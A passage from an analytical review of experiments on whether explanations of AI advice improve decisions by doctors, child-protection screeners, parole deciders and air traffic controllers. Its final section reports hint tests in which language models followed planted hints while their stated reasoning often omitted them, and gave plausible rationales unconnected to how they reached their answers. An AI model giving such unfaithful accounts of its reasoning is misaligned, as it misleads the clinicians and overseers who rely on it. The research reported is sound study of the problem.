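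Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians could resist the AI's errors, but this is weaker than it sounds, because people who are right one time in nine have few correct diagnoses to lose. The physicians' failure to use the AI's good advice is more striking. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI would be right about 79 percent of the time, so a physician who always put its suggestion first would have been right more than twice as often as these physicians were. Many did make some use of the suggestion, since the right diagnosis appeared among their three answers in about 60 percent of cases, up from 16 percent without AI, but none of the explanations brought them close to the AI's accuracy.

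Some physicians gave their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, while others saw the AI's from the start. When the AI was wrong, those who had seen its diagnosis from the start did worse.

### Marking bleeds on brain scans

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) reported on a trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which visual annotations helped clinicians find bleeding inside the skull. The trial has the same design and number of participants as an experiment described in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024). Fifty radiologists and 75 less specialised participants, some of them trainees, each read 50 head scans three times. They worked without AI, with the AI's verdict, and with the verdict plus annotations on the scan, in separate sessions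 and in random order. The verdict was right in 80 percent of cases.

Yesil's main figure is an odds ratio of 1.84, which would raise a clinician who is right on 80 percent of scans without AI to about 88 percent. But the figure compares annotated advice with no AI, and it covers only the cases in which the advice was right, so we can learn little from it about what the annotations added or what happened when the AI was wrong.

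Gaube and colleagues report that annotated advice reduced underreliance and improved participants' performance and confidence, particularly in the more difficult cases in which there was a bleed. Participants, especially the less specialised ones, also rated annotated advice as more useful than a verdict alone. It did not make them faster, presumably because they had to check what the annotation showed.

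The trial's other conclusion is that rejecting good advice did more harm than accepting bad advice. This is partly because the design included 40 right verdicts and ten wrong ones, which gave clinicians four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. Still, many systems in use are right more than 80% of the time, so the same imbalance exists in hospitals.

A mark on a scan is partly an explanation and partly a more precise recommendation, because it gives a location, as the heatmaps on circuit boards did. Existing software such as the qER tool that Novak (2026) studied displays the relevant slices with an overlay on each suspected abnormality. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, an earlier experiment, also found that accuracy was highest with annotated AI advice and that doctors from outside radiology benefited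 considerably. But all the advice was correct, so the experiment could not show whether annotations also make wrong advice more persuasive.

### Fifty-one imaging studies

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Of these, 33 (65 percent) involved ten clinicians or fewer. The reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, partly because they automatically rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk.

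Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 reported an increase, and 23 of the 34 that measured diagnostic decisions reported an improvement. But the second count includes the neurosurgeons, because they did better with the AI and the heatmap than alone, even though adding the heatmap to the prediction made almost no difference. Such a count is therefore little help to a hospital deciding whether to pay for the explanation.

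The better studies are less favourable. Besides the neurosurgeon study, the low-risk group includes an experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues in which 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed displays. The simplest showed the AI's confidence, and later ones also marked the tumour's location. With more detail, the clinicians understood the display less and diagnosed less accurately than with the simplest version, but their trust stayed the same. Another low-risk study surveyed 97 clinicians, who considered heatmaps understandable and trustworthy, but it did not test their diagnoses. In a third, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood what the AI showed them.

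Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations make clinicians more or less likely to accept wrong advice. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. One of the two that found harm, the Pavia study by Bergomi and colleagues, had no AI-only comparison. Ud Din and colleagues say it showed 86 percent agreement even with wrong predictions, but that figure covers right and wrong predictions together.

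The reviewers conclude that the type of explanation matters, and that similar cases and counterfactual images are more promising than heatmaps. They suggest that doctors have to compare possibilities when they use such explanations, but only have to look at a heatmap. In one experiment, the accuracy of 16 readers rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent when they saw similar past cases. In another, ten clinicians were more accurate when they saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. Both results are plausible, but the samples are very small.

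In the larger study that Ud Din and colleagues cite as their best evidence, Mertes and colleagues randomly assigned 118 people to see either counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heatmap. The counterfactuals did better on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, and satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, as the experiments with photographs of meals showed.

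Three studies of prostate scans allow a rare comparison within one specialty. In two of them, radiologists found heatmaps of little use, mainly because the heatmaps marked the wrong places. In the third, seven radiologists used an interactive system that explained its output through medical concepts, and both their understanding and their scoring of the scans improved. The studies differed in other ways too, but the complaint about misplaced marks is specific enough to take seriously. Radiologists waste time if they check these marks and are misled if they don't.

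### Thirteen studies of performance

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) included only studies with at least 30 health professionals. Of the 45 studies it found, 13 tested whether explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse with explanations than with the same kind of AI support without them.

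This tally is weak evidence that explanations help overall, because whether a study finds a significant effect depends heavily on its size. The median study in the review had 86 participants. Split into two groups, a study of that size would have only about a 7 percent chance of finding a significant result if the true effect were Haag's average of 0.09 standard deviations. Six null results are therefore unsurprising. The other seven are harder to explain, because small effects alone would rarely produce five clear gains and two clear losses in 13 studies. Some of the studies used more sensitive designs, and journals may prefer clear results, but it also seems likely that explanations help with some medical tasks and do harm in others.

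In three studies, clinicians accepted wrong advice more often when it came with an explanation. In two others, explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI, as a useful explanation should. Jackson and colleagues could not explain why the results differed.

Expertise did not have a consistent effect either. Nine studies found that AI support in general helped experts and non-experts about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more. The effect may depend on the case. In one experiment, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the AI was uncertain. Experts may be able to settle a borderline case by weighing the AI's reasons against knowledge that novices lack. The insulin study found the largest gains among junior doctors, but the AI's advice was usually close to the specialists' choice, so juniors could gain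 a lot just by following it.

### In hospitals

Experiments with stored images leave out the interruptions and responsibility of real work. Only two of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in working clinics, and Ud Din and colleagues classify four of their 51 studies as prospective deployments.

The best known of the four took place in California in the spring of 2020. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile, Hurt and colleagues, 2020) describes how emergency doctors at two hospitals used a tool that coloured chest X-rays by the probability of pneumonia at each point. Over a month, research assistants remotely surveyed 45 doctors about 202 X-rays. In 41 cases, or 20 percent, the doctor said the tool had contributed to a decision, most often about the treatment plan, further tests or how long the patient stayed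 in the department. Several doctors said they had ordered a COVID-19 test because of the tool, and that some of these patients tested positive and went into quarantine.

Ud Din and colleagues report instead that the doctors did not change their decisions, and they present this as a warning that success in the laboratory may not carry over to clinical practice. They also describe the coloured images as Grad-CAM heatmaps, a kind of explanation. Neither description matches the original report. The colours were the model's output, a map of probabilities, and there was no separate recommendation for the map to explain. Carlile and colleagues could have shown a single number, but they chose the map so that doctors would interpret it alongside other clinical information.

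The original report is limited evidence because the doctors judged the tool's influence themselves, those with the strongest opinions of it may have been the most likely to respond, and the researchers did not check whether the changed decisions were better. The finding that four in five responses reported no influence is still informative. The doctors had examined the patient and could read the X-ray without the tool, so they had no reason to act differently when its output matched their own reading.

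In the second deployment, Liu and colleagues tested software that grades the narrowing of neck arteries from ultrasound video during the examination. Ud Din and colleagues report a significant improvement in diagnosis across three centres, but this is the combined effect of the software's grades and explanations. In the third, by Bashir and colleagues, 46 clinicians at six hospitals used a system that checks ultrasound scans of unborn babies. It outlines the anatomical landmarks that a good image should contain to explain its assessment of image quality, and clinicians found these outlines useful in 72.4 percent of cases. This seems a sensible use, because the person holding the probe can take another picture if a landmark is missing. The fourth, by Pham and colleagues, used a system modelled on what radiologists intend to look for in an image.

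None of these studies tested explanations in daily use. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that measured what happened to patients, and none that followed clinicians for long enough to see whether they learned when to trust the system or stopped reading the explanations. The insulin system from He and colleagues has been running in a Shanghai hospital since December 2022, and doctors see its reasons only if they press a button labelled "Expand explanation". A good first step would be to record how often doctors press it and for which patients.

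### The dispute over post-hoc explanations

In 2021, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that existing explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. A heatmap shows which part of an image was important to the model's output but not which feature in that part mattered. The doctor has to guess, and may assume it was the feature a doctor would have used. They recommended that developers validate models thoroughly, both inside and outside the hospital where the models were built, and warned against requiring explanations.

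Other critics object to post-hoc explanations in principle. Rudin argues that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model completely, the model would be unnecessary. Babic and coauthors call these explanations "fool's gold" because they satisfy a doctor's wish to understand without providing any understanding.

Hatherley and colleagues set out these objections to answer them. They point out that human experts also give reasons that don't describe how they reached a judgment, that their colleagues rely on those reasons anyway, and that scientists learn a lot from simplified models that are literally false. They also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how changing a model's input would affect its output, and argue that a doctor who can do this has a working understanding of the system. Finally, they reject the assumption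 that an explanation is worthless unless it solves every problem that opaque models cause.

So far the trials support the pessimists on whether explanations help in practice. Heatmaps barely helped the neurosurgeons and failed to protect clinicians from a biased model, and the physicians in the skin-disease trial did best with the prediction alone. Ghassemi worked on that last trial, but its result agrees with those of other groups. Where explanations did help, they usually avoided the problem that Ghassemi and colleagues had identified. The dermatologists could read what the system had found as well as where, and doctors can often recognise a bleed on a brain scan once someone points to it. The dermatologists' result is weak support for post-hoc methods, because the developers had trained that system to recognise the features it named.

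The evidence gives less support to the objection in principle. The insulin researchers adjusted their explanations to fit medical common sense, which may have made them less faithful to the model, and clinicians still did at least as well with them as with the dose alone. They did worse only when the reasons made no medical sense. An approximate explanation can evidently be useful, or at least harmless. This mostly supports Hatherley and colleagues, but if doctors respond to whether a reason makes medical sense, a sensible reason for a wrong dose will probably persuade them too.

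Their comparison with human experts also overlooks that a doctor who doubts a colleague's reason can ask another question, and the answer may bring up evidence that the doctor had not considered. Doctors can't question a heatmap this way, and the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial did not become suspicious when one looked odd. It is also unclear whether predicting a model's behaviour helps a doctor who already has the output and needs to know whether it is right. For evidence of better decisions, Hatherley and colleagues rely mainly on Senoner and colleagues' results for radiologists, who did not catch more of the AI's mistakes.

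Validation, the alternative that Ghassemi and colleagues prefer, would have been much more effective than heatmaps against the biased models. A developer who compared results for patients aged above and below 80 would have found the fault before any doctor saw the model. But validation does not make doctors use a good model. The primary care physicians did not use most of the help available from a fairly accurate system. The readers of brain scans lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, though annotations reduced the problem.

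Hospitals could instead tell doctors how well the system performs. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, this increased clinicians' trust. But two others compared explanations of individual cases with general information about a model's design and overall performance. The case-specific explanations led to better decisions in one and to more agreement with the AI in the other. A doctor who has only an overall accuracy figure must still work out whether the system is wrong about a particular patient. None of these comparisons offered the error rate for similar patients instead.

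## Child protection, parole, air traffic control and defence

Researchers who test doctors can usually compare their diagnoses with a specialist panel's or with a later test result, but many other decisions can't be checked this way. If a child-protection worker decides not to send anyone to a family, the agency may never find out whether the child was in danger. A parole board that keeps someone in prison doesn't learn whether that person would have committed another crime. Two air traffic controllers can resolve the same conflict in different ways and both be right. Researchers therefore can't easily count how often people followed wrong recommendations, because nobody knows for certain which ones were wrong.

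Partial results can mislead too. Suppose a hotline receives 100 reports, and 30 of the children need help. With a risk score alone, workers investigate 45 families and find 25 of these children. With an explanation added, they investigate 20 families and find 16. The share of justified investigations rises from 56 to 80 percent, but the workers miss 14 children instead of five. The change would look like a success to the agency because it wouldn't see the missed children.

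### Miscalculated scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a machine-learning tool at its child-protection hotline. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener looks up the family's records, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor then decides. The tool shows a score from 1 to 20 without an explanation. At first, the score reflected how likely the county was to remove a child from home or how likely someone was to report the child again. If the score for removal was 18 or higher, the tool flagged the case, and closing it without an investigation required a supervisor's approval.

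A technical fault then created an accidental experiment, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova analysed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool ignored parts of some families' histories. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those workers had seen by the end of 2017. Most of the scores workers had seen were close to the recalculated ones, but some were far off.

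The workers compensated for some of the wrong scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 percent of the others. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15 percent of those in the second. Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57 percent of the cases that the tool had flagged by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all flagged cases.

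*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a later paper with the same main title, acknowledges that the fault did not affect cases at random. Families whose scores were too low may have been at higher risk in ways that any experienced screener would have noticed. The researchers therefore adjusted for the type of allegation, the individual call worker and the month. Workers were still more likely to investigate cases whose scores were too low, and those investigations were more likely to lead to services.

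In the later analysis, however, workers seemed to investigate wrongly flagged cases more often than similar cases without a flag, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This would be overreliance on the flags, but there were only 41 such cases, and neither difference met the researchers' standard for significance.

Nobody knows whether an explanation would have helped. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have noticed the fault if the screen had listed the tool's inputs. A screener who saw "previous reports: 0" beside a family with six previous reports would have known something was wrong. But a faithful explanation would have presented the false zero as a fact about the family, and the researchers also warn that workers might have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records, which were correct throughout.

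### What the call screeners knew

In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors at the hotline to see how workers caught such errors. The workers relied heavily on details the tool did not have. In one case, the score seemed high because of a father's record, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but a relative whom the caller considered dangerous was visiting the family. Screeners also recognised feuding parents who kept reporting each other. Each call added to the number of past reports, which raises the score, even though the child might be safe.

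A feature attribution could correctly show that repeated reports had raised the score, but the screener would still need to know why people had made those reports. The attribution could help the screener see which fact to question, and several workers wanted it for this purpose.

The county had deliberately told workers little about the model because it worried they would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted, but workers experimented anyway. Some guessed the score before running the tool, as a game with colleagues, and some left out a family member and ran it again to see how the score changed. They learned a good deal this way, but some of it was wrong. Many believed larger families always scored higher. More parents or alleged perpetrators did raise the score, but more children lowered it. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs.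 Such experiences made some workers distrust the tool.

Workers sometimes followed the tool even when they distrusted it. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the flags, and some workers felt pressure not to override them too often. One said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Another said the score had never changed their recommendation, but then switched to recommending an investigation after seeing a high score. An explanation cannot remove this pressure, and counting how often workers agree with the tool would overstate how much they trust it.

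### Immediate danger and removal within two years

By the time of the visits, the tool predicted whether the county would remove a child from home within two years. The screeners mainly wanted to know whether the child was safe now. A 15-year-old who skips school may have a high score because the family has a long history with public services, even if there is no immediate danger. Some workers thought the longer view could complement their own but were unsure how to combine the two. Others rejected basing the decision on a long-term prediction.

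Removal also depends partly on what the agency does. One screener pointed out that the agency's involvement increases the risk of removal, because only the agency can remove a child. A high score therefore looks wrong if an investigation leads to help that keeps a family together, even though investigating was a good decision, and looks right if the agency removes a child unnecessarily.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, asked workers at the same hotline how researchers should judge their decisions. One worker objected to counting a removal as proof that an investigation was justified, because investigations are meant to avoid removals. A supervisor proposed looking only at the first 90 days, since later events may have nothing to do with the original report. For example, a child might go into care a year later because a single mother had died.

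The researchers also showed the workers sketches of possible new screens. Of the eight who saw a list of factors the tool did and did not use, six found it helpful. All eight who saw a screen that let them exclude information, such as a dead relative's record, liked it. Six of nine expected similar past cases to be of some use, but one supervisor asked, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." Others feared that showing past decisions would entrench past bias. Nobody tested whether the screens would improve decisions.

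### Judging decisions by hospital records

In a Colorado trial with a sample size of 4,681, reported in *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly chose reported families for whom child-protection teams could consult a similar risk score. They then used hospital records to compare later harm to children in these families with later harm to children in families for whom the teams had no score. Hospital records are a better measure than removals because admissions don't depend directly on the agency's own decisions, and the records cover children whose families nobody investigated.

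Children in the group with the score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams consulted the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available, but they did not simply follow it. They investigated about as many families as before, and no more of the families with high scores. Their notes suggest they talked more about family structure and recent changes, which the score did not capture. The score may have saved them from searching through old records, leaving more time to discuss the new allegation.

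The trial tested only access to a score. Researchers could use the same design to compare a score alone with a score and an explanation, without having to decide the right answer in each case. Such a trial would have to be large, because the score reduced a combined index of harm by only 0.05 standard deviations and an explanation would probably add less. Hospital records also miss harm that nobody treats.

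### Fairness explanations in parole decisions

Some designers want explanations to reveal whether an AI system treats groups of people unequally. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with 48 online participants in the United States, half of them Black and half white. None were recruited as parole officers. The participants read profiles based on real defendants from Florida, whose later offences were on record, and decided whether to grant parole. The researchers assigned each criminal history to Black and white men and women alike, so that it was not linked to race or sex.

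The explanation was a chart of the AI's supposed bias and the features that contributed to it. Its definition of fairness compares how often recommendations to deny parole are right in each group:

bias = share of denials that are right for the majority − share of denials that are right for the minority

If 70 percent of the denials are right for white candidates and 50 percent for Black candidates, the bias is 20 percentage points. Other definitions, such as equal rates of denial, could lead to a different conclusion about the same system.

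Each participant made decisions without AI, with an AI recommendation, and with both a recommendation and a chart. Accuracy was about the same in all three conditions. Daish and colleagues measured unfairness as the absolute difference between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white candidates. This gap was smallest with the chart, and they conclude that fairness explanations significantly reduce bias compared with deciding without AI.

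However, participants made different numbers of decisions in each condition, which affects the gap. With eight decisions, four about Black candidates and four about white candidates, one lucky guess changes the gap by 25 points. With 32 decisions, it changes the gap by about six points. The last column of the table gives the average gap expected from unbiased people who are right 60 percent of the time.

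| Condition | Decisions per person | Correct (%) | Gap by race (points) | Gap expected by chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 60.2 | 26.6 | 27 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 59.4 | 16.7 | 19 |
| Recommendation and fairness chart | 32 | 59.8 | 11.1 | 14 |

The observed gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink at about the rate chance gaps would. The gaps between men and women follow the same pattern. Daish and colleagues report that they found no significant effect of the unequal numbers of decisions in a simulation before the experiment, but this calculation suggests that the unequal numbers alone could explain the result. A fair test would give every participant the same number of decisions in each condition.

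The researchers also report that the average share of correct denials rose from 45 percent without AI to 63 percent with the chart. This is hard to reconcile with the unchanged overall accuracy. Half the candidates had reoffended, and participants without AI were right 60 percent of the time, so at least 55 percent of all their denials, taken together, must have been right. The 45 percent average may be lower because some participants denied parole to very few of their eight candidates, in which case the improvement would again be a result of the study's design.

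The recommendations were right half the time and the charts were generated with random numbers, so neither contained useful information. This let the researchers control what participants saw, but the experiment could not show whether a true account of bias helps people correct it. Participants followed the AI about as often with the chart (56.6 percent) as without it (58.9 percent). They found the screen harder to use with the chart, rating it 65 out of 100 compared with 73 without it.

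This definition of fairness requires knowing how often denials of parole were right. A real parole board cannot check this directly, because it can observe new offences only among the people it releases.

### Familiar solutions in air traffic control

When two aircraft are on course to come too close, a controller might turn one or change the other's altitude. Both solutions may be safe, so rejecting an AI system's proposal isn't necessarily a mistake. A simulator can measure whether the aircraft stay far enough apart and how much longer their routes become, but experiments have often measured whether controllers accept or like the advice.

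Fennedy and colleagues summarise several of these experiments. MAHALO, a European research project, varied how much its system revealed about a proposed solution. The simplest display showed only the new course. The second added a diagram of the possible solutions, and the third also included a table of details such as what the automation would do, when and why. The project separately varied *conformance*, how closely the advice matches the controller's own way of resolving conflicts, and measured acceptance, agreement, workload and subjective feedback. Conformance had measurable main effects, but the amount of explanation did not.

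A likely reason is that a controller already understands a familiar solution. If she normally turns the slower aircraft behind the faster one, and the system proposes the same, she knows why it would work and what to watch for afterwards. An unfamiliar solution may be just as safe, but she has to check its effects on the rest of the traffic, and a longer explanation gives her more to read while the aircraft keep moving.

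Advice designed to match a controller's habits can also repeat the controller's mistakes. If designers judge the advice only by how often controllers accept it, they may build a system that makes controllers more comfortable but no better at their work. An unfamiliar proposal that is better than the controller's own plan is more useful than a familiar one, and a good explanation could help most in that case.

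Another European project, ARTIMATION, compared a proposed solution shown alone with two fuller displays. One used green and red areas to show the good and bad solutions the algorithm had explored. The other showed a timeline of the aircraft's movements, a less efficient alternative, and what to do if the controller acted late. The controllers preferred the solution alone. In a separate experiment by Pushparaj and colleagues, controllers also preferred no explanation. The explanations affected their trust and brain activity, but there was no evidence that they answered the controllers' questions.

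Such preferences are weak evidence about performance, but controllers in another part of ARTIMATION gave a specific reason for their dissatisfaction. They saw predictions of take-off delays explained with SHAP, LIME or a third method, DALEX. They liked DALEX best but criticised all three methods because the features in the explanations had little relevance to their work.

### Seconds to read an explanation

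Designers are now trying to fit explanations into the time controllers have. *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for the control tower at Alicante airport in Spain, which has a single runway. The assistant estimates when each aircraft will land and calculates the order of landings and take-offs that uses the runway for the least time.

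Its explanations use an adapted version of McDermott and Folds's framework for military command and control, which matches the amount of detail to the time the reader has. The table compares the first four levels of the two designs, though the levels correspond only roughly.

| Level | Military framework | Reading time | Alicante tower | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main claim | About 10 seconds | Overview of traffic | Under 5 seconds |
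| 2 | Main reason added | About 30 seconds | New sequence and main reason | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | Fuller justification | About 5 minutes | Data behind the change | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | Basis of the justification | About 30 minutes | Log of all changes, read after the shift | 1 to 5 minutes |

The military framework has two further levels, which take an hour or more to read. The Alicante team dropped levels that controllers considered unnecessary.

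If a busy runway handles 40 aircraft an hour, the controller has 90 seconds for each, so reading a one-minute explanation would take two thirds of that time. The designers therefore expect controllers to rely mostly on the second level. After considering several versions, they chose to show little more than the time at which each aircraft should use the runway. If two aircraft swap places, the text also states which one now goes first. Controllers learn little about the algorithm from this, but they can check whether each time is realistic given the aircraft's position and speed.

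So far, the team has held only early sessions with simple prototypes and has not measured whether the explanations improve decisions or reduce workload. The same uncertainty applies to military use, where the available time varies even more. An intelligence assessment like the one in the CETaS exercise may leave time for the longer levels and for confirmation from other sources, but an operator facing an incoming missile may not have ten seconds for the main claim. If there is no time to read an explanation during the decision, people have to learn the system's strengths and weaknesses beforehand. Venditti and colleagues suggest using the longer explanations in training, so controllers can study the assistant's reasoning before they work with it.

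## Explanations written by language models

A language model can write a paragraph of reasons for almost any recommendation, and people can read it without training. For the payment that scored 580, SHAP might attribute 90 points to failed payment attempts. A language model might instead write that two payments failed before this one, that the card has never been used with this address, and that thieves often try several stolen cards in a row. The fraud analyst can look up the first two claims in the account history and judge the third from experience. The analyst can't check the 90 points this way because they only describe how the model scored the payment.

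An explanation written by a language model may have little to do with how the system reached its output. This can happen when a random forest produces the score and a language model writes the explanation, but also when one language model supplies both the answer and the reasons. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when information from the question passes through the written steps, known as a *chain of thought*, and those steps determine the answer. Reasoning is unfaithful when the information reaches the answer without passing through the steps.

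Checking each statement in a rationale can't reveal whether the model took a shortcut to its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's reasoning can be complete and correct without having caused its answer. To find out what caused the answer, researchers have to change the input and see whether the answer changes.

### Tests with planted hints

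Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion or a leaked answer key. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint influenced it, and faithful stated reasoning should include that influence.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, mentioned hints that had influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hints also tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which reordering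 the answer options changed the answers of two older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. Neither model's reasoning mentioned the order, and both produced detailed arguments for wrong answers.

Young repeated the Anthropic test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7 percent of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 percent of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. The exact figures depend on how the answers are classified, and three methods applied to the same answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

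Most people who use these systems read only the final answer, which reveals less than the reasoning before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, and searched the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint. Such words appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4 percent of cases, in both in 32.4 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained any. Searching for keywords is crude, because a word such as "source" or "pattern" can turn up for other reasons, and a short answer may leave out the hint along with everything else. Even so, a reader who saw only the answers would usually not have known that a hint was involved.

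Commercial models behave similarly on medical questions. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models answered 86 to 92 percent correctly. When the prompt ended with a hint naming a wrong option, they chose that option 74 to 85 percent of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51 percent of these wrong-hint cases, while the other two models' almost never did. Claude still followed the hint about as often as the others, so mentioning it did not prevent errors.

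Patient files naturally contain many hints about the diagnosis. Suppose a colleague has written "probably pneumonia" in the notes. A language model may adopt that diagnosis and then cite the fever and the cough to support it. A doctor may then think that the colleague and the model reached the same conclusion independently, when the model took it from the notes. The reasons it gives could all be accurate, so checking them would not reveal the mistake.

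Afolabi and colleagues also blacked out, one at a time, the passages of the question that each model had quoted in its reasoning. The answer changed only about 10 percent of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that the stated steps often did not drive the answer. This evidence is weaker than the hint test, because a good doctor who saw four signs of a disease would also keep the diagnosis without one of them. The researchers also found that blacking out a passage was more likely to correct a wrong answer than to spoil a right one, but ChatGPT had initially given only eight wrong answers.

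### Predicting a model from its explanations

Written explanations can still be informative about a model without being complete. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether they help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. A model judges, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. The observer, which is another language model, then predicts the first model's answer for a real patient who differs in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

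gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the net share of an observer's errors that explanations remove. If an observer is right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30 percent. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about it that an outsider could not work out from the case.

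Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations misled all five observers. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

This is good evidence that written explanations carry information about a model's behavior. It is only indirect evidence that they help with decisions, because Buçinca and colleagues' experiments with meals showed that predicting a model well does not guarantee better decisions. Also, the observers were language models, which may process explanations more thoroughly than people do.

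Experimenting on a model may be a more reliable way to learn what influenced a particular answer than reading the reasons it gives. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In 26 of 30 attempts to explain a function called randomNum(max, min), the model Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" as "a" and "b", the error occurred in one of 30 attempts. The original names had caused the error, even though the arithmetic was visible in the code.

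An investigation of this kind costs one or two dollars, which is too much to spend on every payment in a fraud queue but little for a company that wants to know why its software keeps making the same mistake. Karvonen and colleagues also gave an AI agent three tools that read a model's internal activity, and asked it to predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than it did by reading the conversation alone.

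### Good reasons and right answers

A reader with one case to decide may care less about faithfulness than about whether bad reasoning signals a wrong answer. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) scored both the written reasoning and the diagnosis in 3,033 pairings of a hospital case with one of ten models. The two scores had a correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three or more points. This may not help a doctor judge a diagnosis by its reasoning, because to score well, the reasoning had to match that of a panel of experts who had already worked out the case. A doctor at the bedside has no such panel to compare it with, and well-written reasons for a wrong diagnosis may seem sound.

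A correct answer can also come with a poor explanation. In a rare neurological case described in *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right condition where most participants had missed it, but its reasoning was incoherent and did not support the diagnosis with evidence. A careful doctor would probably have dismissed the diagnosis. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that on 150 medical exam questions, correct answers often came with less faithful explanations than incorrect answers did. One possible reason is that a model can recall the answer to a familiar question without working through it, then write reasons that played no part in producing the answer.

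### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

The most favourable trial with professionals is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans, typing the diagnosis in their own words. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no justification, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

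Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than the group that saw the diagnosis alone (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points more accurate than the group that saw the list (3.2 to 16.3). The 7.2-point gain over the diagnosis alone is much larger than the average of about one point in Haag's meta-analysis.

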